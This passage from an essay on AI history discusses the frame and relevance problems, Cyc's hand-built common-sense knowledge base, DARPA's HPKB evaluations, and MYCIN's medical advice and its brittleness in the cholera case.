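Fodor gives the example of someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. That person has far too many beliefs to search through for such a small decision, yet people make it in a moment. Fodor's argument was directed at computation over stored, sentence-like descriptions, and whether it also applies to neural networks is a separate dispute.

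Fodor dismissed the expert systems of his day, along with scripts (stored descriptions of how familiar situations usually go), as "jumped-up habits". He believed they left out the most characteristic feature of thought, the ability to connect seemingly unrelated subjects.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. In *So how does the mind work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Fodor compares everyday common sense with what the whole scientific community has achieved over millennia. Connecting botany with astronomy may take generations of specialists, but one person can decide whether to take an umbrella by looking out of a window. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* defends a modified form of the comparison.

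Dietrich and Fields attack the standard of rationality in the second and third premises. They argue that a fact's relevance often becomes clear only afterwards. If people could recognise relevant facts beforehand, they would already know which information bears on a cure for AIDS. Dietrich and Fields say that no physical system, whether a computer or a brain, could meet Fodor's standard. If they are right, the argument can't show that people do something computers can't.

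Shanahan and Baars dispute the fifth step. A large store of facts isn't necessarily slow to search, because the number of comparisons in a well-organised index grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, reaching about 30 for a billion facts. Internet search engines find every page containing a given pair of words in a fraction of a second.

But someone has to type the words into a search engine. Shanahan concedes this in his entry on the frame problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A machine could quickly look up everything it knew about bananas and mandolins, but it would first have to work out that they mattered to its task. Fast lookup shows that a large memory is manageable, but it doesn't explain how the machine knows what to look up.

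Shanahan and Baars's own answer is the global workspace, an idea from Baars's theory of consciousness. Many specialised processes run at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The winning process's information goes out to all the others, which react to it and compete again. No central process decides what is relevant. In a truck built this way, the plan to cross the river might go out to every process. A process that tracks rainfall could then issue a flood warning, which could prompt another process to check whether the bridge is usable.

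The global workspace is a good reply to the claim that a machine can't work out which facts matter, because it shows how information from any domain could influence a decision without one process examining everything. It helps the truck's designers less, because they would still have to build a rainfall process that responds to rivers and a way to rank its warning against messages about fuel and tyres. If they forgot about floods, the truck would have no process to warn of them.

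### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

An obvious engineering response is to write rules about which facts are relevant in each context. For example, the rules could tell the machine to attend to the cup when making tea and to the shelf under the cup when cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, objected that the machine must then recognise which context it is in.

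Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes Dreyfus's example of a program that has to identify two dots in a picture as eyes. To do this, it must first recognise a face. To pick out the features of the face from the shadows and highlights, it needs a wider context, such as a home, where one would expect to find people. It must also recognise that context by its relevant features, treating the people as significant and not the clouds. Since each context depends on a broader one, Dreyfus concluded that the AI researcher faces "a regress of contexts".

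Wheeler applies the same reasoning to rules of thumb. If a machine uses them to choose which facts to consider, it needs a method for choosing between the rules, and then a way to choose that method. He also cites the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who make the related point that a system can't judge whether a stored item is relevant until it has retrieved it, although the purpose of judging relevance is to avoid retrieving everything.

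The regress stops if something outside the program settles the context. A face-matching program at a passport gate doesn't need to work out that its images show people, because an engineer pointed the camera at the place where travellers stand. Dreyfus's argument is strongest for a machine that moves between contexts without anyone telling it that the context has changed.

Another reply draws on bounded rationality, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's view that people have limited time and computing power and settle for decisions that are good enough. Drew McDermott pointed out that people often miss consequences of their actions even when they have all the information needed to work them out, as beginners at chess constantly do. Dennett similarly suggested that if people seldom paint themselves into corners, it may be less because they plan well than because they remember stories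 about fools who did, and check their progress as they go.

Fodor answered that appealing to human limits doesn't explain why people, who ignore most of what they know, usually ignore the right things. Wheeler turns this into a dilemma. If a mental shortcut applies only in certain contexts, the machine has to recognise those contexts, and the original problem returns. If the shortcut applies everywhere, there is no reason to expect the facts it leaves out to be irrelevant. Even Shanahan and Baars, who are much more hopeful about computation than Fodor, call human fallibility a "red herring" here.

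Fodor is right that bounded rationality doesn't explain how people select relevant facts, but it does lower the standard a machine has to meet. A truck that turns back when it finds the bridge down can be useful without predicting the flood, as long as the worst outcome is a wasted trip. A machine that launches missiles would need a much better guarantee that it had not overlooked anything.

### Sleeping dogs and fridgeons

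Under McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, which STRIPS and most later planners use, a program leaves a fact unchanged unless its action is listed as changing it. This would have saved R1D1 from reasoning about the walls, but it has the same weakness that destroyed R1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's location. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location is now wrong. A designer who thinks of this can add a rule that contents move with their containers, but the strategy itself gives the robot no way to tell whether it has updated everything that changed.

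Fodor objected to the strategy on more abstract grounds. Letting sleeping dogs lie makes sense only if most things stay the same when something happens, and he argued that this depends on which properties one counts. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes a property Fodor invented to show this. Every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is running, and only then, so turning the fridge on or off changes a property of every particle. If that property counts, it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged.

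Logic can handle fridgeons, since a single short formula could state what the fridge switch does to all of them. The harder task is to justify leaving such properties out. Gryz replies that people leave this one out of their everyday reasoning because it doesn't matter to what they are doing, not because it is odd. They leave out the location of an elementary particle for the same reason, though that is a natural property and changes even more often than the state of Fodor's fridge. On this view, the fridgeon argument is another case of the relevance problem, applied to the choice of vocabulary.

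The designers of a planner make this choice when they draw up its list of fluents. Driving changes only one of the truck's six fluents because they chose to record its position. If they had instead recorded its distance from each of 1,000 places, a single drive could change all 1,000 distances. An experienced designer would choose position without thinking about it, but the logic provides no reason to prefer it.

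Some AI researchers thought the philosophers had changed the subject. Patrick Hayes, who named the frame problem with John McCarthy, wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McCarthy was more polite in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), but he too wanted to keep the name for the narrow problem and find another for the general one. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, called Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" reinterpretation.

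This complaint about terminology is fair. Successor-state axioms solve the problem that McCarthy and Hayes described, and Fodor's examples don't show otherwise. Dennett, who apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing their term, reasonably argued that if solving the narrow problem only moves the difficulty elsewhere, the name might as well move with it. In the truck example, the axioms no longer have to list everything that driving leaves unchanged, but the truck still can't use them to work out that the road matters.

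### Robots that look instead of remembering

All these arguments concern machines that store a description of the world and reason about it. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building robots that stored very little information about the world. In this approach, called behaviour-based robotics, many simple control loops connect sensors fairly directly to motors. One loop might turn the robot away from nearby obstacles while another keeps it moving. The robot has little stored information to update after it acts, because it can sense its surroundings again.

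This has an advantage for the truck. A control loop that stops the vehicle whenever the camera detects no roadway ahead will work after a flood, an explosion or slow decay, without an axiom for any of them. It would also have stopped the truck at the washed-out road beyond the river, provided the camera could detect the gap.

Dreyfus held that the frame problem arises from a mistaken picture of intelligence as the manipulation of stored facts, and that skilled people arrive in a situation already prepared for what normally happens there. This gave him some reason to approve of Brooks's approach, but he thought Brooks had avoided the problem instead of solving it. He wrote that Brooks's robots respond "only to fixed isolable features of the environment ...". The truck's camera loop reacts to a missing roadway because a designer decided that missing roadways matter. If the road is intact but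 someone has recently dug a hole in it and filled it in, the same loop lets the truck drive over what may be a mine.

A machine that only reacts also has trouble with anything out of sight. Someone has to decide before loading whether the cargo should go over the bridge or by a longer road, and the bridge isn't visible from the depot. *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* makes a similar objection. It accepts that internal descriptions give rise to the frame problem, but argues that such descriptions are necessary for higher abilities, such as reasoning about what would happen if things were different. It proposes that a mind builds its descriptions afresh to suit the context, from an interplay of memory and current input.

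Dreyfus's own alternative is no more complete. He favoured the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience shapes stable patterns of activity that classify possible responses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Dreyfus did not explain how people work out what is relevant when they have to step back from a situation and think. Wheeler argues that acting fluently within one context and adapting to an open-ended range of new ones need different kinds of mechanism. Control loops like those in Brooks's robots are a plausible mechanism for the first. Gryz judged in 2013 that the success of Brooks's project had been "rather limited".

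### Narrow domains and open ones

Much of AI made progress without settling any of this, because engineers can often fix the relevant facts beforehand. In the usual method, as Wheeler describes it, designers choose a world that is nearly static and closed, with a small number of contexts, and list everything that could matter in each one. If that makes the program too slow, they have it treat everything as unchanged unless a rule specifies a change, or they add rules of thumb for the particular task. In such a world, Wheeler writes, the frame problem is "no more than a nuisance". Dennett notes that the early version of Shakey, the robot for which researchers developed STRIPS, operated in surroundings so bare that it was feasible to consider every frame axiom.

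The relevance problem grows with the openness of the domain, meaning the range of unlisted things that could turn out to matter. Chess is a closed domain, even though it has more possible positions than any computer could examine, because its rules fix which facts determine whether a move is legal. A supply truck's journey involves far fewer decisions, but a rainstorm, a rumour or a change in the front line could affect it.

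Engineers can partly control how open the program's environment is. They can fence off the depot yard to keep pedestrians out, or have a dispatcher check the road every morning. In the second case, the dispatcher notices what matters for the program, much as physicians did for MYCIN. The program may then perform very well, but its record is weak evidence of how it would do without the dispatcher.

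McCarthy's notes on Dennett describe a drawback of this specialisation. Existing programs, he wrote, work because someone has debugged the particular collection of facts they contain. A program that has drawn only true conclusions may start to draw false ones when somebody gives it more true facts. McCarthy gave this instability as an example of what AI researchers called "brittleness". Suppose the planner has the rule that the truck can cross the river if there is an intact bridge. The rule gives correct answers while the database contains one road bridge. Then a surveyor adds an intact footbridge. When the road bridge collapses and somebody records that, the planner still concludes that the truck can cross. Every entry is true, but the rule relied on the unstated assumption that every bridge in the database could carry the truck.

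The usual repair is to change the rule to mention road bridges. Dennett described the same cycle in programs built on scripts, which do well while the world matches their stereotypes but can't recover gracefully when it doesn't. A designer then adds a provision for the case that went wrong, in effect betting on what will happen next. McCarthy thought it should be possible to tell a machine something useful without redesigning it, and noted that the person telling it need not understand much about how it works. If a scout radios "only the footbridge is left", a human driver needs no further explanation, because the driver already knows roughly how heavy trucks are and how wide footbridges are. A program can use the message only if somebody has supplied that knowledge too.

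## Why has common sense been so hard to write down?

Giving programs that kind of knowledge was one of the earliest proposals in AI. John McCarthy presented *Programs with Common Sense* in 1958 and published it the following year. It describes a program called the advice taker, which people could improve just by telling it facts as sentences in logic. In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and their car is also at home. Given general statements, such as that a person can walk around a home and drive around a county, the advice taker should deduce that this person needs to walk to the car and drive to the airport.

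This proposal keeps facts separate from the procedures that use them. McCarthy later illustrated the benefit in *Common Sense Knowledge* with the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain why there was or wasn't one. It also helps a homeowner predict that the dog will hear an intruder step on the gravel. An if-then rule like MYCIN's ties the fact to a single use, so McCarthy doubted that such rules could represent everyday knowledge adequately.

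### What everyone knows

McCarthy's lecture lists the main areas of everyday knowledge, several of which were hard to state in logic. The first area on his list is events, and the methods he knew of, including the situation calculus, did not cover events that overlap. In a cholera patient, for example, the antibiotic kills bacteria while the damaged intestines lose fluid, and the outcome depends on both.

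Knowledge of physical objects is often partial. A lecturer who can see part of the front of someone in the audience has only a vague idea of the shape of that person's back, but doesn't expect it to stick out two feet. Similarly, everyone knows that a glass of water that falls off a podium will break within a fraction of a second and that the water won't splash ten feet. They don't work this out from the equations of fluid flow, which most people don't know and nobody could solve fast enough to decide whether to jump out of the way. These rough ideas are good enough to act on, but an axiom has to state something definite, so its writer must decide how far the water can splash.

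People also know things about knowledge, including how to find out what they don't know. Someone who doesn't know which flights go to Singapore may know that an airline guide lists them. And they know about other people's beliefs and wishes. McCarthy suggested that an advanced medical program might need to include the fact that a patient won't take a bad-tasting medicine unless convinced it is necessary.

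### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought writing such knowledge down was a huge but feasible job. In 1984 he left Stanford to lead AI research at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas. There he and a team of philosophers, linguists and computer scientists began entering facts one by one, as Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* recounts. They called the project Cyc, short for "encyclopedia", and Lenat later continued it at his own company, Cycorp.

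Lenat traced brittleness to missing everyday facts. He argued that people who meet an unfamiliar problem fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. An expert system can do neither, because it contains only knowledge of its specialty. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) adds that this gap persisted partly because building an expert system took so much labour that engineers cut corners, and they could almost never reuse the rules in the next system. Lenat wanted a shared store of everyday knowledge that could support many programs.

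According to *From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant*, the original plan had three ten-year stages, each requiring between 200 and 1,000 person-years. The team would first build the knowledge base, a step it called "pump priming", and then move on to natural language. Lenat expected the system to eventually learn for itself.

Cyc stores its knowledge as assertions in CycL, an extended form of logic. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, show how to describe Martin Luther's burning of a papal document in 1520. Two of the assertions are:

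- (isa BurningOfPapalBull SocialGathering). The burning was a social gathering.
- (relationInstanceExistsMin BurningOfPapalBull attendees UniversityStudent 40). At least 40 university students attended.

Cyc's existing definition of a social gathering requires people to communicate, so it normally excludes a group waiting for a lift. The program can deduce from the first assertion that the burning was an event and that somebody attended it.

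If the entry said only that Luther destroyed the papal document he burned, the program could conclude that the text no longer existed anywhere. The entry therefore has to distinguish the text from its copies and state that he destroyed a copy. People already know that burning a copy of *Moby Dick* doesn't destroy the novel, so they have no reason to write this distinction down until a program gets it wrong.

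Other assertions restrict how terms can be used. For example, (arg1Isa biologicalMother Animal) means that anything with a biological mother must be an animal. The system can therefore reject the statement that Julia gave birth to a prime number. This check can catch nonsense, but not a plausible mistake, such as an entry that names the wrong mother.

Many everyday statements are true only in certain circumstances. Cyc handles this by dividing its assertions into microtheories, which are bundles of statements that share the same assumptions. For the supply truck, two entries with made-up names might be:

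(ist SummerRoadsMt (not (canDriveOn Truck River)))

(ist ArcticWinterMt (canDriveOn Truck River))

Here "ist" means "is true in". A truck can't drive on a river in summer but may be able to in an Arctic winter, when the river is frozen. The two statements would contradict each other in a single theory but can coexist in separate microtheories. Both microtheories can inherit general facts about trucks from a broader one, so nobody has to enter those facts twice.

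Microtheories give engineers a good way to record that a fact depends on its context, but somebody or something still has to work out which context the program is in and choose the right microtheory. If the ice thaws early and the planner is still using ArcticWinterMt, it may send the truck into the river. Dreyfus's objection about recognising contexts therefore applies to Cyc too.

Searching a store of this size with a general theorem prover would be very slow, so Cyc also has modules for common types of reasoning. One module answers questions about time by converting statements into a graph of the order of events and searching it.

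### What the effort produced

In 1995, Lenat reported that about 100 person-years of work on Cyc had produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. According to Matuszek and colleagues, by 2006 Cyc had taken about 900 person-years and contained more than 2.2 million assertions. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 an assertion.

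The number of assertions is a poor measure of progress, because a smaller knowledge base can be a better one. By 1998 Cyc's staff had entered millions of axioms by hand but had reduced them to just under a million, partly by replacing specific statements with more general ones. Larger knowledge bases are also harder to keep consistent. Matuszek and colleagues acknowledged complaints that OpenCyc, the free portion of Cyc, was formally inconsistent, and replied that this was hard to overcome in a very large knowledge base built mostly by hand.

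Cycorp used the knowledge base in several applications, including CycSecure, which assesses the security of computer networks. But general use took much longer than the original timetable implied. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready, 31 years into the project.

Since Lenat's death in August 2023, outsiders have disagreed about what he achieved. *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* (Marcus, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who called Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could capture significant portions of common sense, and the most advanced knowledge base in the range of thoughts it could express. Forbus's group had used Cyc's representations for decades, so he knew the system well but wasn't a detached judge. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had written a paper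 with Lenat, was more reserved. PlanetKR's notice to researchers, *Douglas B. Lenat*, quotes his view that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown at least part of the way.

Liu concludes that the Cyc project failed. Lenat had predicted that, once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would learn by reading and by running its own scientific experiments. He repeatedly said a breakthrough was close, but it never came.

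Liu is right about that prediction, but it sets a much higher standard than reducing brittleness. A knowledge base could fall far short of general intelligence and still make ordinary programs more reliable. Some researchers still see a use for one, even though language models now learn a lot of everyday knowledge from text. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, a 2025 proposal, notes that work on Cyc continues and recommends an open framework for using modules of knowledge in practical applications, with conventions that contributors agree to follow.

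### A test on military questions

The ideal test of whether everyday knowledge reduces brittleness would compare programs with and without it on problems their builders had not seen. DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases (HPKB) programme came fairly close to this. It ran from 1997 to 1999, cost $34 million and involved more than 15 universities, laboratories and companies. It aimed to build large knowledge bases quickly, partly by reusing existing ones.

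Its organisers shared Lenat's diagnosis. They gave the example of a program that schedules heavy-lift helicopters but contains no knowledge of evacuating civilians. The program is useless to a commander who suddenly has to evacuate a lot of people. They thought that with a little common sense it might suggest an unconventional use for the helicopters.

The crisis-management problem used a fictional conflict in which fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran leads to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Programs had to answer questions such as what risks Iran would face in closing the strait. Possible answers included economic sanctions and a limited military response. The evaluators generated questions from templates with slots for details such as countries and actions, which allowed billions of combinations, too many for anyone to prepare an answer to each.

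Two teams competed. One, led by the company Teknowledge and including Cycorp, used the full Cyc knowledge base. The other, led by the contractor SAIC, used Cyc's most general vocabulary along with several smaller knowledge bases. Experts scored each answer from 0 to 3 for correctness and also graded its explanation, its sources and the program's formal version of the question.

In June 1998 the evaluators gave both systems about 110 new questions. The teams had four days to improve their systems before the evaluators retested them on the same questions and a new batch of similar ones. Then the evaluators changed the scenario, gave the teams several days to enter knowledge about the changes, and repeated the process.

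Both systems did worse on new questions. On sample questions that the teams could study beforehand, the Teknowledge system got full marks for correctness on nearly 80% of those it answered and the SAIC system on nearly 70%. On the first new batch, both got about 60%. They improved to about 70% when retested on that batch, then fell back to about 60% on a new batch of similar questions. After the scenario changed, the Teknowledge system led by about ten percentage points. It also answered more questions in every round.

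This is some evidence for Lenat's view, because the system with more everyday knowledge performed better on the changed scenario. But the teams also used different reasoning software and started from different levels of preparation, so the lead can't be attributed to common sense alone. Cyc's existing knowledge was also far from sufficient, since the Teknowledge team had to add about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions for the first year's crisis problem alone.

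SRI International, a research institute on the SAIC team, measured how much of Cyc's vocabulary it could reuse. *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999) defines the measure as the share of the items a task needs that an existing knowledge base already contains. *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) reports that this share was 16% for building SRI's knowledge base and 8% for the material it used to answer questions.

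These low figures don't show how much Cyc's coverage varied by subject. Its vocabulary had everything SRI needed to talk about time, and useful terms for causes and benefits, but no term for a ballistic missile. The figures are also a weak test of everyday knowledge, because the part of Cyc that SRI used contained categories and relations but no general if-then statements.

SRI's mistakes are more informative than its average scores, which covered between one and eight questions of each type and left out answers that scored zero. When asked what interests lay behind sanctions against an ally, the system did not account for the target being an ally. It also treated a trade agreement as a sensible Chinese response to American sanctions, because sanctions harm China's economic interests and trade helps them. The experts rejected this answer. The program also needed some knowledge of how governments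 respond to pressure, which is arguably closer to political expertise than to common sense.

The programme's battlespace problems tested more specialised knowledge. In one, four research groups looked for military convoys and sites in simulated radar data, which contained nearly 1.8 million reports of vehicle movements. Three groups reported convoy results and found between 64% and 85% of the 726 convoys. The University of Massachusetts scored best with a program that searched for vehicles that stayed a fixed distance apart. The group had planned to look for characteristic fluctuations in those distances, but the simulated vehicles kept them constant. The rule therefore fitted the simulation very well but would probably have done much worse on a real road.

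The systems were much worse at identifying sites. They detected roughly 40% to 60% of them but got the type right, or nearly right, for only 10% to 15%. No human attempted the same task, so it is hard to know whether these scores were poor. The Teknowledge team also ran out of time to finish integrating several of the movement-analysis programs, so the results provide little evidence about the value of Cyc's common sense.

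The other battlespace problem was similar to the supply truck's. A program had to work out how an enemy could get past a destroyed bridge or a blocked tunnel, and how long that would take. Cyc's general knowledge helped, because a single rule, that using a device requires control over it, covered bulldozers, mine ploughs and vehicles for clearing rubble. But the two planners built inside Cyc did not perform best. The evaluators judged that systems from the University of Southern California and George Mason University performed at an expert level. The Southern California system attempted every problem, while George Mason's attempted fewer and got more of them right.

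These two systems also drew on shared vocabularies, some of them derived from Cyc, so they had some common-sense knowledge too. The result still suggests that a million everyday axioms mattered less than detailed knowledge of bridges, river banks and military engineering. The Southern California team warned that adding such knowledge gets harder as coverage grows, because the parts affect one another. Once a program can plan mine clearance, for instance, it has to treat fording a river differently.

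In the second year, teams built programs to criticise outline plans for ground combat. *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base for Course of Action* (Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues) describes how the George Mason entry, Disciple-COA, took its basic vocabulary from Cyc but started with no rules. A military expert taught it by working through examples. To judge whether a plan was secure, the expert asked whether an enemy reconnaissance unit was present and whether the plan destroyed it. Disciple-COA then generalised each step into a rule.

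Tecuci and colleagues report that their programs outperformed the others in both years, although the first year's ranking depends on how much weight one gives to the correctness of answers over their number. In its next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, DARPA kept looking for faster ways to enter knowledge, and Cycorp built a system called KRAKEN for it.

### Facts, or the ability to use them?

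Lenat could explain HPKB's mixed results by saying that Cyc didn't yet contain enough knowledge. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, offer another explanation, that facts were only part of what was missing. They define common sense as an ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience to achieve ordinary, practical goals. They agree with Lenat that expert systems failed partly because they lacked obvious facts, and they think collecting such facts was worthwhile, but they consider having facts very different from using them at the right time.

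Brachman and Levesque describe systems like Cyc as "fact calculators". A person picks a question and presses a button, and the system produces an inference. Lenat once demonstrated Cyc with complicated inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*, but he chose the question and decided what the system should do with it. The answer didn't affect what Cyc did next, because Cyc had no goal of its own in the matter. By 2019 Cyc had more than 1,100 reasoning modules, which Brachman and Levesque thought helped it reach new conclusions but didn't solve this problem.

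On their account, people spend much of the day following routines, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. When something unusual happens, they use common sense to find a quick explanation or next step, and if that doesn't work, they stop to think more carefully. A program that did the same would have to detect when its routine no longer applied, select which knowledge to consult, and recognise when a quick answer wasn't good enough.

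Suppose the truck approaches a normally busy village and finds the streets empty. A human driver might stop and wonder whether the residents know about an ambush. A program could contain many facts about ambushes and still drive on, because empty streets don't violate any condition in its plan.

A defender of Lenat could treat this as another missing fact and add an assertion that unexpectedly empty streets in a war zone may mean danger. That would help in this village, but the program would still need a reason to check how busy the streets were, out of everything it could check. The relevance problem is therefore a serious difficulty for the view that facts are enough. It is equally serious for Brachman and Levesque, who admit that nobody has a clear idea of how to build a system that consistently shows common sense. They propose a research agenda, whereas Lenat at least had a method people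 could follow.

The two views make different predictions about why a program fails. In the earlier example, the planner sends a truck to cross a river where only a footbridge is left. An investigator could ask the program whether a footbridge can carry a truck. If it can't answer, it lacked the fact, as Lenat would expect. If it answers correctly, it had the fact but failed to use it, which would support Brachman and Levesque.

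SRI's mistake about sanctions seems to be of the second kind, since the question stated that the target was an ally. A defender of Lenat could still say the program lacked a general statement about why countries punish their allies. But if every failure to use a fact counts as a missing fact about when to use it, no result could count against Lenat's view. A fair test would have to specify in advance what the knowledge base was supposed to be sufficient to do.

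A test of Lenat's diagnosis would also have to let the program work without prompting. In the crisis-management tests, the evaluators posed every question, so no system had to detect a problem on its own. Engineers could instead run the same truck controller through a series of unannounced incidents, first with 10,000 everyday facts and then with a million. If failures kept falling as the number of facts grew, Lenat's diagnosis would look right. If they levelled off while the program could still answer direct questions about what had gone wrong, the next step would be to try a mechanism that interrupts the plan when something unexpected happens, without adding any facts.

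## Why did expert systems fail, and did brittleness end the 1980s boom?

Nobody tested the expert systems of the 1980s that way, but their commercial history is a rough substitute. Companies paid for programs that held a specialist's knowledge and almost no everyday knowledge, and by the early 1990s most of the early ones had fallen out of use. The evidence suggests that brittleness was only part of the reason. Missing common sense kept expert systems out of many jobs, and revising their rules was expensive, but cheaper computers, inflated forecasts and ordinary management trouble probably did at least as much to end the boom.

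### A consultation with MYCIN

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains two ways an engine can work. Suppose one rule is that A implies B and another is that B implies C. In forward chaining, the program starts from the known fact A and applies the rules until it reaches C. In backward chaining, which MYCIN mostly uses, the program starts from the question of whether C is true. It finds the rule that concludes C, which requires B, then the rule that concludes B, which requires A, and asks the user about A.

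The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows this with a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis whom doctors at Stanford had treated without the program's help. A stained sample of his spinal fluid had shown no organisms, so MYCIN had to infer the likely bacteria from his history. Its 35th question was whether he had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed rule 545, which says roughly this:

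- If the infection is meningitis,
- and the stained sample shows no organisms,
- and the infection is bacterial,
- and the patient has no history of neurosurgery,
- and the patient is more than ten days old,
- and the patient caught the infection in hospital,
- then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5), *Staphylococcus* (0.3) and *Pseudomonas*.

MYCIN had reached this rule by working backwards from its top-level goal, which was to choose a treatment. The rule for that goal requires a list of organisms to treat. Rule 545 is one of the rules that can add organisms to the list, so the program checked its conditions in order. It already had the man's age from an earlier answer, and it had run seven other rules to establish that the infection was bacterial. Only the last condition was still unknown, so it asked the user.

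The numbers in the rule are certainty factors, which express how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion and are not probabilities. MYCIN multiplies a rule's factor by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. It was not quite certain that this infection was bacterial, so *E. coli* got 0.74 instead of 0.75. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y(1 − x). Two rules worth 0.5 each therefore give 0.75, and further support brings the total closer to 1 without passing it.

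After 43 questions, MYCIN listed four organisms to treat and recommended ampicillin and gentamicin together. It calculated both doses from the patient's weight and warned against mixing the drugs in one bottle. It also handled some irregular input that its designers had foreseen. It corrected the spelling when the user typed "MAEL" for the patient's sex, and it accepted an answer in hours when a question asked for a number of days.

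In this design, the rules determined what was relevant. MYCIN asked about burns because a rule linked burns to *Pseudomonas*, and it never asked about anything that no rule mentioned. This kept the consultation quick and focused, and left the relevance problem entirely to the people who wrote the rules.

### How good was the advice?

Within its field, MYCIN's advice was as good as a specialist's. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with human prescribers on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked the cases from hospital records. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN's operators used. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received in the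 comparison.

Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer. Each prescriber therefore received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
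| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, whereas two of the five specialists each missed one. The doctors who had treated the patients covered them all too, but they tended to do it by prescribing several broad antibiotics at once.

The judges faulted MYCIN, a rule-based program, no more often than they faulted leading doctors. Its margin over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that it was better than the specialists. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one of MYCIN's three "failures", it prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges had done, while the other four wanted a second drug as well.

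Yu and colleagues credited the result partly to thoroughness. Doctors say that you have to think of a disease to recognise it, and a program always checks for a rare disease once somebody has entered it. But every case in the study was meningitis, and doctors had already examined the patients and written down their findings. The study is good evidence for the first half of the edge claim, that rules work in the situations their authors anticipated, but it didn't test them outside those situations.

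### The cholera patient

The standard example of brittleness is McCarthy's cholera case, mentioned earlier. The two weeks of tetracycline MYCIN recommended would probably kill the bacteria, but its advice included no treatment for fluid loss, which would probably kill the patient first.

McCarthy used the case to show that MYCIN can't identify its own limitations. One likely reason is that it can represent so little. MYCIN has terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It can record that an infection began in hospital, but it has no concept of a hospital, an illness or a death, so it can't detect that a patient will die before a treatment ends.

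People who repeat the story often leave out McCarthy's caveat that a physician would presumably know the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. When a member of his audience proposed that a patient is safe only if two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) have common sense, McCarthy replied in *Common Sense Reasoning* that it wasn't clear whether MYCIN needed any. The cholera case was also a test McCarthy ran on the program, with no patient involved.

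The missing knowledge was only partly common sense. A designer could have added a rule stating that cholera kills through dehydration, which is medical knowledge. It is common sense that a cure is useless if the patient dies first, but this would have helped only if the program also contained information on how fast cholera kills. MYCIN's field was blood infections and meningitis, so a simple check on the site of infection could have made it reject the case without either fact.

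MYCIN did reject some cases. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user entered the newly discovered bacterium, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". It gave confident bad advice in the cholera case because its vocabulary included the cholera bacterium, which let the rules run. A program can detect a missing word much more easily than a missing rule.

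MYCIN never went into routine use. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted thought it would be fine to sell to doctors if somebody kept its knowledge up to date, but others objected that it couldn't recognize when a case was beyond its limits. There were also practical obstacles. The team first wanted a program that would monitor prescriptions automatically, which meant connecting three separate Stanford computers. They built a question-and-answer program partly to avoid that work, so a doctor who wanted advice had to type in the patient's history. Yu and colleagues listed cost, legal implications and acceptance by doctors as open questions.

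### XCON and the price of changing rules

The great commercial success among expert systems was R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation later called XCON. Digital and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in 1978. Digital sold its VAX computers as collections of parts, typically about 90 per machine, and customers' orders often left something out. R1 checked each order, added or substituted parts, and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together.

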